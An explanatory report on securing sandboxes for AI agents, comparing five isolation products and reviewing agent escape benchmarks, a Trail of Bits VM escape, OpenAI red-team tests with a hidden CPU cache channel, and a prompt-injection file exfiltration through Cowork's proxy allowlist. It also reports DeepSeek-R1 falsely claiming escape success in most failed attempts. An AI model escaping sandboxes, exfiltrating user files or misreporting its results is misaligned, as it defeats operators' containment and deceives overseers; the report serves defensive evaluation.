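The two researchers installed all five on one physical server and kept the default settings. They assumed a single operator running hostile code on their own machines, which leaves out attacks between customers and side-channel attacks on the processor. They measured attack surface, information leaks and extra protections on running sandboxes, and used public records and source code to assess vulnerability history, patching and fuzzing. They didn't attempt any escapes or publish an overall ranking.

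| | arrakis | e2b | microsandbox | gVisor | daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation layer | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker | libkrun | gVisor | runc |
| Distinct host system calls under a light workload | 5 | 13 | 22 | 33 | 57 |
| Risky kernel features within reach, out of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Host details leaked, in 28 tests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Extra protections active by default, out of 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
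| Protections an operator can't add without changing source code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Isolation layer current in May 2026 | No | No, if self-hosted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous public fuzzing of the isolation layer | No | No | No | Yes | Narrow |

These figures describe the products as they were in May. The study is the first of two planned parts, and the second would cover what each product adds around its isolation layer, such as network controls and the handling of secrets.

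### Attack surface

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured attack surface in two ways. They ran a light workload in each sandbox and counted the distinct system calls that reached the host kernel. Then, from inside each sandbox, they tried to reach 14 kernel features that had been involved in past attacks, such as mounting a file system, tracing another process or creating a virtual network device.

The two counts rank the products very differently. arrakis made the fewest distinct host calls but left the largest number of risky features reachable. gVisor ranked fourth on distinct host calls but left the fewest risky features reachable.

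The rankings differ because the two counts often concern different kernels. In arrakis, the guest kernel handles requests for the risky features. It is a fairly complete Linux kernel and supports most of them. The monitor outside the virtual machine needs little from the host to keep it running. In gVisor, the Sentry handles these requests, and it lacks many of the features. But it relies on the host kernel for memory, files and coordination, so it makes a wider range of host calls than the arrakis monitor does.

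daytona has no second kernel, so both of its counts describe the host's own. That makes its 11 reachable features much more worrying than microsandbox's 11. An attacker who exploits one of them in microsandbox normally gains control of the guest kernel and still needs a flaw in libkrun or KVM. In daytona the same attack may give control of the host.

Neither count covers the worst case, in which an attacker has taken over the monitor and can make any host call that its filter permits, including calls that a light workload never needs. e2b made 13 distinct calls, but Firecracker's filter permits 55, more than twice the 24 that Agache and colleagues reported in 2020. gVisor made 33, and its filter permits 84. microsandbox had no filter, so an attacker who took over its monitor could try any system call in the host kernel.

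The most important feature within reach in arrakis is nested virtualization, which means starting virtual machines inside the virtual machine. The default image lets ordinary code in the sandbox use it, which exposes more of the host's KVM code than a sandbox needs to. The researchers confirmed with harmless requests that the feature worked, and stopped before creating a virtual machine. They couldn't tell whether arrakis's developers had intended to offer it.

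A smaller attack surface helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's maintainers closed that route in version 10.6, which made any unknown flaw in that code much harder to reach.

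A Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which the security company Theori disclosed in April 2026, shows the same effect in sandboxes. It let an ordinary program take full control of nearly any Linux system released since 2017. Srnka (2026) told e2b's customers the day after the disclosure that the company's design protected them, in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*. Srnka is e2b's head of engineering, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov's analysis largely agrees. They found that the flaw applied directly to runc's containers, could affect a microVM only through its guest kernel, and mostly didn't apply to gVisor.

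The researchers also measured what sandboxed code could learn about the host without escaping. In daytona, it could read the host's kernel version, processor model and disk serial numbers. In gVisor, it could read the host's total memory and the product name stored in the host's firmware. A kernel version helps an attacker choose an exploit, and a serial number identifies the machine across sessions, though such details don't let code escape by themselves.

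### Default settings that switch protections off

For the third measurement, the researchers checked which of seven standard Linux protections were active around each product's isolation software. These protections included system-call filters, mandatory access rules and a limit on the number of processes. The researchers then used the source code to work out whether an operator could add the missing ones.

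runc supports all seven. But daytona's own code starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default system-call filter and its access rules and rules out two more of the protections. An operator can't change this in the settings. A fifth protection, the limit on processes, is missing because daytona's code never passes such a limit to Docker.

microsandbox had none of the seven active, yet an operator could in principle add every one that the researchers were able to check. (They couldn't check SELinux, because their server used a competing system.) That makes microsandbox easier to strengthen than daytona, although its score for active protections is lower. gVisor's four aren't comparable with either, since they form part of its basic isolation and don't sit on top of another barrier.

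The researchers didn't test whether the products still worked with the missing protections switched on. They suspected that at least one protection, which maps the administrator account to an unprivileged one, would stop some microVMs from starting, so an operator who wants it has to test it.

Conflicting settings can turn off a protection in well-established software too. In one project that Anthropic examined, one option required clients to prove their identity with certificates. Another was supposed to delay that check but disabled it, and the software accepted both without a warning for 21 years. TechRadar reports that, across the 25 projects, the software accepted 162 combinations of settings whose effects the documentation didn't explain.

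### Vulnerability history

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the CVEs that each isolation layer received in the 24 months to May 20, 2026.

| Software | CVEs | What the flaws allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | Writing outside the monitor's allotted memory; overwriting host files |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | A possible escape; reading host data |
| gVisor | 3 | Two leaks of host information; extra privileges inside the sandbox |
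| runc | 4 | Four escapes, one of them limited |
| libkrun | 0 | None published |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Too many for the researchers to classify |

The kernel's vulnerability total is more than 300 times that of the five isolation layers combined, which is the main argument for keeping untrusted code away from the host kernel. The comparison isn't a fair measure of quality, because the kernel is far larger and code in any given sandbox can reach only some of its flaws.

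The types of flaw are more informative than the totals. All four of runc's flaws let code reach the host, including the three escapes disclosed in November 2025, while none of gVisor's did. Firecracker had only two, one in the monitor and one in the jailer, but both crossed from the sandbox toward the host. Firecracker has the tightest system-call filter of the five, which limits what an attacker can request from the host kernel but can't remove mistakes from Firecracker's own code.

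libkrun's zero is the easiest number in the table to misread. It could mean that libkrun has no serious flaws, that nobody has looked hard, or that its developers repaired some without requesting a CVE. The first is unlikely in about 72,000 lines of code. The researchers found no public fuzzing of libkrun and no academic study of its security, so they thought the second most likely and left it out of their ordering. microsandbox may turn out to be perfectly sound, but its users have much less evidence for that than gVisor's users have.

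A new search for flaws can quickly change such a record. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard lists flaws that Claude models found, including the more serious of Firecracker's two. It also lists a runc flaw that isn't among the four in the study and could let a malicious container image write to the host's file system. Firecracker's users were already exposed before anyone published its flaw, when its count of known flaws was lower.

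Projects also have different rules for which flaws qualify for a CVE. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* sets three conditions: the flaw must generally cross the sandbox's boundary, the attacker must not control the sandbox's configuration at the start, and the same problem must not occur in other sandboxes. Taking over the Sentry alone doesn't count as an escape.

These rules are reasonable, but they shorten the list of CVEs. runc's 2025 escapes depended on custom mounts. gVisor's maintainers treat control over a container's mounts as control over its configuration, so they might have declined to issue CVEs for comparable flaws. The rules are also flexible, since one of gVisor's three CVEs concerns privileges inside a single sandbox, a type that the policy normally excludes. A customer can therefore learn almost nothing from a difference between three CVEs and four.

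The researchers' verdicts also depend on these counts. gVisor was the only one of the five products that they judged, without reservations, to meet their standard for resisting escapes, partly because none of its CVEs was an escape. That verdict is plausible given gVisor's five reachable features and its fuzzing, neither of which depends on its rules for CVEs.

### How repairs reach a running sandbox

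After a flaw becomes public, a sandbox stays exposed until the developers of the isolation layer release a fix, the maker of the sandbox product adopts it, and the operator installs the new version. The researchers measured how long the first two steps took.

Developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor normally keep a flaw secret until the repair is ready and publish both together, so the gap between disclosure and repair was usually zero days. In runc's whole history, 15 of 16 CVEs followed this pattern, and the gap for the other was 26 days.

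The second delay was far longer in two products. arrakis adopted version 44.0 of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025 and still used it 471 days later. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 releases in that time, including one in February 2026 that fixed a flaw that exposed host data and one on May 14 that fixed a flaw that could lead to a complete escape. The fix for the first flaw was available by the time the flaw was published, but arrakis had added a delay of at least 90 days.

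e2b had kept the same default build of Firecracker for 399 days in the version that customers run themselves. Firecracker's developers repaired the more serious of their two flaws on April 7, and at least 44 days later that build still lacked the repair. The company had produced newer builds, but the one whose purpose the researchers could identify addressed an unrelated fault. e2b's own cloud service may use a different build, which outsiders can't see. A customer of that service would have to ask.

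daytona did well on this measurement and badly on most others. Its standard installation uses a recent version of Docker, which comes with a repaired runc. But an operator who departed from daytona's instructions and installed Ubuntu's own package of runc could still have had the three 2025 escapes, because Ubuntu's maintainers considered the repair too intrusive to add to that release. Two operators could therefore run the same version of daytona and have quite different exposure.

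So a microVM that misses patches for months may protect less well than a well-maintained design with weaker isolation, at least against attackers who use published flaws. This doesn't mean daytona was safer than arrakis in May 2026, because daytona still exposed the host kernel directly and its operators also depended on prompt patches to that kernel.

gVisor's developers work in a different order. For four recent flaws, they released the repair between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider this strictly better than publishing both together, because operators have the repair before the public learns of the flaw. That's true for operators who install every release. Operators who stay on an old version get no warning for up to 15 months, and during that time an attacker can study the public code changes and work out what they repaired.

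The "zero days" figure for the other projects also needs careful reading, because it counts time only from publication. Anthropic's figures give some idea of the wait before that. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 suspected vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably mistaken.

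Maintainers have complained about that. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He found that 19 described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low severity. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public register and argued that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers.

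Even if both complaints are valid, there may still be a real backlog of unfixed flaws. Anyone with a similar model may find the same flaws before maintainers fix them. A sandbox maker therefore needs a quick way to adopt fixes, even if its isolation layer has few CVEs. Anthropic notes about its own count that a released fix may still not be widely installed.

### What continuous fuzzing adds

A modern fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program run code earlier inputs had not reached, then alters that input to get further. Over months it builds a collection of inputs that reach deep into the program. Reviewers who fuzz software for a few weeks, as 7ASecurity did with Incus, stop when the contract ends. Continuous fuzzing keeps going and tries the collection on each new version, so it can catch a mistake that a developer introduced the day before.

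gVisor has the strongest public fuzzing of the five isolation layers. A fuzzer called syzkaller sends it long, unusual sequences of system calls, and anyone can see the results on a public dashboard. The Linux kernel has a similar arrangement. For runc, Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs two tests, which cover only a small part of the code. The researchers found no fuzzer in the public code of Firecracker or libkrun. Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker privately, but customers can't check that.

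Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing tests, but their automated checks on each proposed change only confirm that the tests compile; they don't run them. One test covers the virtual disk code, which contained the flaw that could lead to a complete escape. A security researcher from the Qubes OS project found that flaw in a manual audit. Regular fuzzing might have found it sooner, though flaws that depend on the timing of several operations are hard for fuzzers to trigger.

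A customer asking a vendor about fuzzing should therefore find out whether the tests run continuously and which parts they cover. None of the five products combined a microVM with continuous public fuzzing, so operators had to choose between a microVM, which exposes less of the host kernel, and the isolation layer with the best public testing.

The researchers also checked how the two Cloud Hypervisor CVEs and the three gVisor CVEs were discovered, and saw no sign that a fuzzer had found any of them. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because a flaw that a fuzzer finds early and the developers fix quietly never gets a CVE, so the flaws with CVEs are mostly those that the fuzzer missed.

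Years of fuzzing still leave some crashes undiscovered. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Two of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points and produced at least a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases.

Fuzzing is weakest against logic errors, which break a program's rules without crashing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers took 21 known logic errors from four projects, including the database SQLite, and gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired source code. In one set of trials the model had to infer from the code which rule the program should obey, and in another the researchers told it the rule. A discovery counted only if the model produced an input that gave different results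 before and after the repair.

| Method | Found when the model had to infer the rule | Found when the researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by the model | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The test is somewhat unfair to fuzzing, because errors that survived for years in heavily tested projects are likely to be ones that fuzzers miss. Some of the models may also have memorized published errors during training. A check for this identified nine errors that no model could recall. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 still found five of them by reading the code.

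Many of the sandbox failures described in earlier sections are logic errors, such as the MXC preview's failure to apply a list of permitted websites on Macs. A fuzzer would detect such a failure only if someone had first written a test that checked the rule.

### Machine-checked proofs

Even when searching only for crashes, a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An eight-byte input has 2^64 possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years. A formal proof covers all possible inputs at once, by reasoning about the program instead of running it.

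The person or model writing the proof first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A simple one has this form:

For every input of at most N bytes, if the stated assumptions hold, the program never reads or writes outside its own memory.

The proof then derives this statement from the program's instructions in small logical steps, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. A wrong step fails the check, so people can rely on the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. They still have to trust the checker and read the specification to know what it covers.

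The best-known formally verified operating system kernel is seL4, which is small, with fewer than 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers proved that the code behaves as its specification requires, a much stronger property than the absence of memory errors. The original proof, from 2009, assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, so a flaw in any of those could still break the kernel.

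Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. Firecracker has 85,000 lines of code and runc has 310,000, by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count. Developers change both constantly, and each change can invalidate part of a proof. Few companies would have tried to verify an isolation layer of that size at seL4's level of effort.

AI models are reducing that cost. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 library entry points would not crash under the stated conditions. The Rocq proof checker verified the proofs.

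Fuzzing tests were a sensible starting point because they already marked where untrusted data enters each library. The proofs then covered inputs that the fuzzers had never tried. One error in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which most fuzzers would never attempt. Another error depended on the order in which a program used its open files. Where Claude found errors, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version.

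The proofs apply to compiled machine code, so unlike seL4's original proof, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But they cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most developers' laptops and cloud servers use other processors. A company that compiles one of the 123 libraries for an Intel machine still benefits from the repairs, but it gets different machine code, which the proofs don't cover.

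An isolation layer would be harder to verify than most of these libraries. Monitors such as Cloud Hypervisor use many threads, and the Cloud Hypervisor flaw that could lead to an escape arose from overlapping operations. The runc escapes involved another program changing a file's location at the wrong moment. A proof about a single-threaded program with nothing else running would not address either kind of flaw.

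Writing the specification is also difficult. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to define how the software should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. It is easy to specify that a sandbox never writes outside its own memory, but specifying that it never gives the agent access it shouldn't have requires a complete account of which access is proper, and that depends on each customer's files and keys. If daytona's developers had specified privileged mode and proved that their code always starts containers as specified, the proof would have been correct, but the protections would still have been off.

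A proof's assumptions can also fail, and testing can reveal it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The proof about zlib relied on the runtime but did not cover it.

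## What tests with capable AI agents show

Much of the hostile code that a sandbox has to contain, such as a malicious package, tries only what its author prepared and fails if the kernel or settings differ from what the author expected. An AI agent can adapt its attack to the machine. It can identify the kernel version, write an exploit for it, see why the exploit failed and keep trying for hours. A sandbox that has withstood ready-made attacks for years therefore needs to be tested again with an agent as the attacker.

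Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite AISI measurements in which models' success at multi-step attacks kept rising with their budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The best run, with a budget of 100 million tokens, completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a public test of whether a model can get out of a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios, each with a planted weakness. Eight are in the container runtime or its settings, six are in the Linux kernel, and four are in the Kubernetes layer. All are documented types of weakness with known exploits.

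The model gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights, and an instruction to read a protected file on the host. It is told that it has to escape but not which weakness to use. The "host" is a virtual machine with no known flaws, so a model that escapes from the container is still inside a second sandbox.

An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact secret text from the file. This rule proved necessary because one model, DeepSeek-R1, falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts.

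In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A security expert had rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others broadly agreed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Estimated time for an expert | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, first round | Claude Mythos Preview, later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
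| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | Escaped in nearly every attempt | Escaped from each at least once |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Escaped in 40% of attempts | Escaped from each at least once |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Never escaped | Escaped from each at least once |

Both models escaped in about half of their attempts. Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, in 16%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

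The researchers soon had to update the paper to include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. The model escaped from every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed in only 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had crashed the sandbox and could no longer run commands. The newer models had 40 times the original token limit, so some of the improvement may come from longer attempts. The public benchmark is now saturated, because a model better than Mythos Preview could hardly score higher. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions a private set of scenarios that the institute keeps for its own tests.

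### What the scores measure

Every sandbox in the benchmark was deliberately made vulnerable, so a success rate of 50% doesn't mean that agents can escape from half of all container sandboxes. AISI reports that every successful escape in the first round used a flaw that was already public. An operator could have prevented these escapes with tighter settings or updates. The scores compare how well agents attack vulnerable sandboxes. They don't measure the security of a carefully configured, up-to-date container, because the benchmark doesn't include one.

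The models also had unusually good conditions for escaping. They were told to escape, nobody was monitoring them, and they had no need to hide. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the results as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system.

Still, some of the planted mistakes are common. One of the three easiest scenarios is escaping a container that runs in Docker's privileged mode, which the expert expected to take less than ten minutes. In May 2026, daytona started every container in that mode. The benchmark did not test daytona, but an operator who knows that a sandbox has one of the 18 weaknesses should now assume that a leading model can find and use it.

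In a separate experiment, the researchers told two models which weakness to look for. With small token budgets, both escaped much sooner, which suggests that models without the hint spend much of their early effort finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but hardly changed GPT-5's. A vendor that tests only with agents that haven't been told the weakness may therefore underestimate an attacker who has read the latest security advisories.

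The models also found four ways to the file that the designers had not intended. Two relied on the virtual machine software's default login details, and two used a different kernel flaw from the planted one. The designers closed these routes before the main tests. Since even specialists building a sandbox to study escapes left these gaps, ordinary developers should expect to leave similar ones.

The benchmark is useful for checking a sandbox against known mistakes. Edera tested its own product on the same 18 scenarios, so the result is evidence about the weaknesses they cover, but it can't show whether an agent would find a new flaw in Edera's code.

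### An agent against an ordinary virtual machine

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test on a target with no planted flaws. A tester at the company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine on a Linux development computer. The virtual machine ran on KVM and QEMU, a large general-purpose virtual machine monitor. To succeed, the agent had to read a file on the host.

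Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before the agent could read the file. That attempt used a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote its own.

The tester then installed the latest kernel available for Debian 12, an older Linux release. This time the agent escaped by combining two flaws in a supporting library. The library's developers had already fixed one without a CVE, but Debian 12 still shipped a version with both. An operator who installed every Debian update would still have been exposed.

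For the third round, the tester built the newest versions of QEMU and the library from source and left out features that the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches and escaped again. During that time, the tester mostly restarted the computer when the agent crashed it. The agent used three flaws that nobody had reported and a fourth that Debian had not yet fixed.

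The same agent also attacked Firecracker. It crashed the host through kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but it didn't escape in the time it had. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time.

The agent escaped from an updated, general-purpose virtual machine, which disproves the claim that such machines will hold any agent. The test involved only one machine and one tester, so it can't show how often such escapes would happen elsewhere. The computer ran an old Linux release with some processor protections switched off. The agent also ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, so that a crash inside the virtual machine wouldn't end the session. This setup could have helped the agent cheat, though the tester could inspect a finished exploit for signs of that.

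The comparison with Firecracker is weaker evidence. Firecracker's small size could explain one failed attack, but so could bad luck or too little time.

Removing features helped in the third round. The agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because the virtual machine had no display. On another route, the host's access rules kept the agent away from the file. Neither obstacle stopped the agent by itself, but each forced it to look for something else.

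### How much a clean result proves

A tester who runs an agent many times without an escape can calculate how high the true escape rate might still be. If the trials are independent and the agent has the same chance *p* of escaping in each, it stays inside the sandbox in all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A high escape rate would make a long run without escapes unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

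(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 trials, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.86, so the limit is about 14%. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by *n* gives almost the same answer.

| Trials without an escape | 95% upper limit on the escape rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the Firecracker test counts as one trial, it belongs in the first row. The result is compatible with almost any escape rate.

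Even a 1% limit on the escape rate per attempt may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one escape. Attempts in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench typically cost a dollar each, so 300 would cost about $300. A harder target would probably need longer and more expensive attempts, but the total cost may still be small compared with the value of what the sandbox protects.

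The trials also have to be independent. If the agent keeps notes from one trial to the next, or an earlier trial has changed the sandbox, the formula no longer applies. Each trial should start with a fresh agent and a fresh sandbox.

### Why the limit doesn't carry over to other attackers

The calculation uses only the number of trials, so it can't account for a better attacker. In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 made about 25 attempts at the five hardest scenarios and never escaped. If those scenarios are treated as equally hard, the formula gives an upper limit of about 11% on the escape rate. That limit was reasonable for GPT-5 with 2.5 million tokens, but Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger token budget, soon escaped from all five scenarios with the same planted weaknesses.

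The limit also depends on how long each attempt runs. In one scenario, nearly all the successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an agent needed a certain amount of work to finish. A thousand shorter attempts could all fail and produce a very low limit, even though one longer attempt might succeed. In another scenario, successful attempts varied widely in length, so an attacker might do better with many short attempts. A tester should therefore report both the number of attempts and the length of each, and include some long ones.

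An agent may also fail to escape because it stops trying. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 gave up before using its token budget, and nearly half of its attempts included what looked like a refusal. Twenty trials without an escape might therefore show only that such a model was reluctant to attack. A tester can check for this by first giving the agent a sandbox with a known weakness. If the agent doesn't escape from it, its failure to escape from the real sandbox is weak evidence that the real one is secure. SandboxEscapeBench is still useful for this check, although it can no longer rank the best models.

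Changes in configuration matter as much as changes in the attacker. An update may close the route an agent used, as happened between the rounds of the Trail of Bits test, and a new feature may open another. A sandbox that passes with one kernel and one set of options therefore needs to be tested again after a substantial change to either.

Evidence about a sandbox can change quickly, as it did for Firecracker after August. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that the security researcher Paulos Yibelo found a flaw that let code in a Firecracker microVM take over the host. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning and spent less than $700 on the model. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles the microVM's traffic, and not in Firecracker or KVM, so a review of only those two would have missed it.

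The demonstration ran Firecracker without its jailer, which production systems are supposed to use and which would have limited the damage. Amazon said the flaw didn't affect its own cloud services. Other operators had to update their hosts' kernels and restart the hosts. iTnews lists kernel versions 4.4 through 6.18 as affected, so the flaw was probably on many hosts in August, including the one where GPT 5.6-Cyber had failed to escape from Firecracker.

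### Testing again as models improve

Yibelo found the flaw during a public challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company whose sandbox for agents uses Firecracker. Before the challenge, the company's chief technology officer had tested the sandbox by having a model without safeguards attack it. According to Vercel (2026), the model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine for experiments and wrote a fuzzer.

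After this clean test, Vercel offered outside researchers up to $1 million in total for flaws they found between August 18 and September 1. This was sensible because the company had tried only one model, and the researchers could bring their own models and experience. Researchers could also earn a reward for getting past the network controls, even if their code never left the microVM.

OpenAI has made repeated testing part of how it decides whether to train and evaluate new models. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tests in which the company's strongest models attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents worked in teams and used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026). They also had the source code, the configuration and notes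 on possible weaknesses.

Those conditions favored the attackers far more than the Trail of Bits test did, so they give better grounds for trusting the defenses that held. But the agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI is still disclosing flaws to several microVM projects. Agents in separate microVMs also exchanged secrets through shared hardware, although in most of those tests OpenAI had pointed them to the channel or told them how to use it.

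In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner protections had already failed. An agent started with full control of its host and tried to reach the internet. Such a test is worth running even when nobody has escaped the sandbox, because it measures how well the next barrier would contain a model that could escape.

After a company repairs the flaws its agents find, it should repeat the attacks, preferably with someone else checking. Outside evaluators have not verified all of OpenAI's repairs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

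## Failures in the parts built around the isolation layer

An agent can often escape more easily through the code around the virtual machine or container than through the virtual machine or container itself. The product's maker has to write this code to start the sandbox, share folders with it, filter its traffic and handle its keys. The code is usually newer than the isolation layer, and fewer outsiders have attacked it.

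In Anthropic's products, the hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), gVisor and seccomp have had no failures that the company knows of, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed in the incident it considers its most consequential. This happened even though Anthropic had expected the weak points to be in its own code. Before it let Claude run programs inside gVisor on claude.ai, it focused its review on the newer parts around gVisor. Isolation layers can fail too, as Yibelo's escape from Firecracker shows.

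A single coding task involves many of these parts. The product starts, reads the project's settings and attaches some of the user's folders to the sandbox. The agent downloads a package from an approved service through a proxy, and may need a key to do so. When the agent has finished, the user's editor and Git tools read the files it changed. Companies have disclosed failures at each of these steps.

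### Startup code

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Users rely on the startup code to do nothing risky until they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let the startup code take risky actions before then.

In the most direct case, a project's settings file could specify a command to run at startup, and Claude Code processed the file before asking for the user's consent. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review a proposed change could therefore have run the stranger's command without agreeing to anything. A sandbox for the agent's commands offers little protection here, because Claude Code itself ran this command while starting up.

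Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the software wait for the user to accept before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as they would a request from the internet. The fix restores the user's choice but doesn't make the settings safe. The prompt is a guard rather than a security boundary, because a user who accepts out of habit still runs them.

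### Shared folders

The code that shares folders must give the sandbox only the folders the user chose. This is difficult because a file in a shared folder may be a link to somewhere else on the host. KubeVirt, for example, twice failed to check such links properly.

Anthropic faced the same problem in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine and shares a folder the user selects. Its engineers warn that the software must find out where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed. If it checks first, it approves a harmless-looking path and then opens a different file.

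Cowork can also share a folder with the agent as read-only, with permission to write, or with permission to write but not delete. Companies can restrict which folders their employees may share. These limits reduce the damage from a mistake elsewhere, although an agent with permission to write can still ruin the files it was supposed to edit.

### The network proxy

Users depended on the egress allowlist in Cowork's proxy to keep their files from leaving. The list had to include the address of Anthropic's service, because Cowork can't work without it. An outsider showed Anthropic that allowing this address was enough to let an attacker steal files.

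The attack began with a malicious file in the user's shared folder. It contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved, so the attack worked without breaking out of the virtual machine.

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the destination offers, where it previously saw the list as safe places to send data. In this case, that permission included uploading files to any customer's account. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that lets requests through to its service only if they use the token issued to that session.

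Anthropic runs this new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. That is a good reason, but sandboxed code can more easily attack a proxy that shares its virtual machine. A reviewer should therefore check whether the restriction still holds if the code gains administrator rights there.

Vercel runs its filter on the host instead, where sandboxed code can't modify it. Writing for the company in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) argued that the real boundary includes proxies, identity services, every permitted destination and DNS (the system that looks up internet addresses).

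Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that in October the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw that could let an agent leak data past Vercel Sandbox's filter through an approved server. AIR's co-founder said Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment.

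AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in the filter, but believed it had existed for a long time. If so, it was probably there during Vercel's August bounty and remained afterwards, even though Vercel had described the right boundary and offered researchers money for finding flaws in it.

### An allowed service with wider network access

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began with something a sandbox had to allow. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models find and exploit software flaws. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models could use the network only to install packages.

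The packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog software product that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory fetches packages from public sources and keeps copies. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but Artifactory could reach the internet, so an agent that could make Artifactory send requests could use its connection.

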